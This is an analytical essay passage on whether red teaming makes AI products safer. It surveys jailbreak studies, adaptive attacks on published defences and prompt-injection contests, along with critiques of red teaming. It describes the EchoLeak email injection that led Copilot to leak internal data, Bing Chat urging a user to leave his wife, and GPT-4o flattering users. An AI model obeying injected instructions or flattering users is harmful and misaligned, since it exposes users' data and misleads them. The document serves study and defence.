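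A stronger test is to have people who had no part in the repairs attack the system, and to measure how much work it takes them to break it. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers this way. These are filters that check what users send to a model and what it answers. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten, and nobody found one.

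If we treat those hours as independent, we can be 95% confident that similar attackers would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. But the filters refused too many harmless requests and were expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Both tests used the same model, so this comparison is cleaner than Google's.

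In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the new version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The first test had therefore been a poor guide to the new version, even though both versions used the same basic design. Both tests concerned weapons, so they don't show how well such filters would stop prompt injection or bad medical advice.

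The UK AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to jailbreak models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in the newer one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives what appear to be the times behind that comparison, about 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one.

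That is a large improvement, but it doesn't extend to every kind of misuse or every model. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with publicly available weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

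More recently, in 2026, Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The seven-hour figure was for a different kind of harm, so comparing the two doesn't show that progress has stopped. Six hours of expert work would put off most casual users, but it wouldn't deter a government or a well-funded criminal group. Once someone has found a jailbreak, they can also share it with others, who can use it without repeating the work.

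FAR.AI, a non-profit, measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how much it costs to find a jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built by combining jailbreak techniques that were already public. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models was above $14,200.

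FAR.AI calls this a minimum standard, and a new technique might still break the two models that passed. The results weaken the case for treating a red team as a sign of safety. Google has had a dedicated AI red team since 2023, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against publicly documented techniques. Which problems a company fixes after testing, and how much it spends on fixing them, may matter more than whether it tests.

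The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 finds that attacks meant to draw out harmful answers have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get those answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It also warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave once people are using it.

### Attacks designed around a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* compared human and automated attackers as part of a larger test of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and tailored it to that defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

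Every type of defence did badly. Two that relied on careful wording of the prompt had held the success rate of a standard set of attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four filters let through 71% of attacks. A defence that relied on a hidden check failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

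The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power and gave the attacking software the filters' confidence scores. A criminal attacking a commercial product would usually have less computing power and less access to those scores. The researchers also consider filters useful against unskilled attackers. Still, a company can't rely on a near-zero score if nobody has tried to design an attack around the defence. The study is a strong argument for adaptive red teaming and a reason to distrust many improvements that companies measure with old attacks.

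The paper comparing the two attack tools reports a smaller version of the same effect for its own defence. Ready-made attacks got past the defence less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded against up to 10% of the known weak spots. The defence did much better than those in the earlier study, though the researchers were testing their own work on small models.

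*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 finished models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the researchers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models failed nearly every test within ten tries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with stricter rules. An attack usually had to make an agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, the agent marks an urgent email about a contract as read and leaves it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. Participants succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

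These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve in a single step, because participants could see the user's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. Even a 0.5% success rate would matter to a company whose agents read thousands of outside messages a day.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models, even though Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection and, in its own study, roughly halved the success rate of its test attacks. The two results don't conflict, because Google's published figures came from the smaller Flash model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also weakest when it operated a computer screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Google's tests had mostly used text, and an improvement there evidently doesn't guarantee much in other settings.

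Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The drop may overstate the improvement, because some of the attacks were developed against the older model. Google's replay test had the same bias.

More recent results suggest improvement at some companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a prompt-injection test in December 2026, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public, failed 94.3% of the time. NVIDIA has had an AI red team since at least 2023, but developers who use an open model often have to add their own protections.

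Gray Swan, the company behind the tracker, also runs these contests. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it sells private tests to AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* (Nusca, 2026) that contestants found it relatively easy to jailbreak every company's models in 2024 and that the developers have since made them substantially more robust. Fredrikson has seen more attacks than almost anyone, but some of those developers are his customers.

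### Three failures that surfaced after release

When a tested product fails in public, the remedy depends on whether the red team never tried the situation, whether it tried the situation but missed the problem, or whether it found the problem and the company released the product anyway.

#### Bing Chat

Microsoft tested Bing Chat for hundreds of hours, but within days of its release in February 2023 the chatbot was making hostile remarks to users. During a two-hour conversation, it urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could push the chatbot into a tone the company hadn't intended, and then limited each conversation to five questions.

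Microsoft also said that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment. This suggests that testers tried too few long, aimless conversations. These are easy to have, but a team has trouble justifying them when it is busy testing for risks such as biological weapons. The company may also have missed an early sign in November 2022, when a user complained on its support forum about a rude Bing chatbot called Sydney, the internal name that Bing Chat later revealed to users.

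#### GPT-4o's flattery

An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter its users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an explanation. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

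People had noticed part of the problem before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements. It had no release test for flattery, even though its staff had discussed the risk. The existing testers needed a way to delay the launch over serious doubts they couldn't support with numbers, and adding more testers wouldn't have solved this. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give such judgements more weight and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

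#### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. They called it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. An attacker only had to send someone an email. If the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could read the message and send internal data to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers made it public in June and said it had not affected any customers.

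Microsoft knew about this type of attack, because Copilot had a filter for indirect prompt injection and restrictions on outside links. Aim's researchers combined several weaknesses to get past both. Microsoft's testers most likely missed this combination, but the company hasn't published enough to rule out the other explanations, including that someone found the flaw and accepted it. The case also supports red teaming by outsiders, because Aim's work led to a fix before anyone is known to have been harmed.

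### The critics and the practitioners

In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked in a paper title whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They reviewed published exercises and research, and found little agreement about what a red team should test, who should do it, what resources it needs or what should happen afterwards. Without such agreement, a company can announce a successful exercise even if it led to no changes in the product.

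Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing about the work of Microsoft's red team, accept part of this criticism. They say that nobody can guarantee an AI system is safe and that the practical aim is to raise the cost of attacking it. They also published their threat-modelling method and several cases, which partly answers the complaint that nobody knows what red teams do. But a few selected cases don't show that most exercises lead to fixes.

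Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that testing a finished model comes too late and covers too little. They want red teams to question every stage of a system's life, from the decision to use AI to the system's retirement. A red team might ask early on what the system must never do, and years later whether changing conditions have made its answers less accurate or whether old training data is still in a backup. They also want testing to cover slow effects, such as people relying on a system too much. They call red teaming "performative" if there is no process for fixing the problems it finds and checking the fixes.

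EchoLeak and the flattery problem both support Majumdar and colleagues' argument, since the first involved several parts of a product and the second a decision by the company. A practitioner could reply that Microsoft already attacks whole applications, and that a team asked to examine everything from the business plan to the backups would have little time left for attacks. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their programme would be difficult to coordinate and that some cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI. They don't test whether following their advice would reduce failures.

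A third group of critics treats red teaming as a social practice. Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft Research, argue that researchers should study whose values decide what counts as harm, who does the work and how it affects them. They compare red teaming with content moderation, where companies for years relied on poorly paid and largely invisible workers to look at disturbing material. The interviews in China, which described low-status testers and a lack of psychological support, suggest that the comparison is fair, at least for some companies.

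Microsoft's varied hiring and OpenAI's advice on testers' welfare suggest that practitioners mostly agree with this criticism. Neither company has shown that these steps led testers to find different harms or suffer less. The criticism also applies to every success rate in this section, because each one measures only failures that someone had defined in advance. GPT-4o, for example, passed its tests in April 2025 because none of them counted flattery as a failure.

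### Why nobody has isolated the effect

None of these studies compares products that had red teaming with similar products that didn't. Companies test their riskiest products the most, so a simple comparison might show more incidents among red-teamed products even if red teaming had made them safer.

Comparing one version of a product with the next doesn't show whether red teaming made it safer, because by the time a company has acted on its red team's findings, it has usually also changed the model, the filters and the monitoring. The attackers and the number of customers change too. Reported incidents may even rise because the company has become better at noticing them.

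The experiment with two attack tools came closer than most to testing whether red teaming makes products safer. It used the same small model and changed only the attacks used in training, so any difference beyond chance came from the attacks each tool had found. But it compared two automated tools with each other in a laboratory, and it measured hijacked tasks instead of harm to customers.

A large company could run a better experiment. Microsoft's red team, for example, can't attack every release. It could keep testing the riskiest ones, choose at random which releases just below the cut-off to test, and a year later compare the number of serious incidents in those it chose and those it didn't.

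Serious incidents are rare, which makes the effect of red teaming hard to measure. Suppose 2% of such products had one each year and red teaming halved that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Microsoft would need about 2,300 products with red teaming and 2,300 without. Its red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The company could get an answer sooner by counting smaller failures or by having new attackers test both groups, but this would measure how easily the products break rather than how many people they harm.
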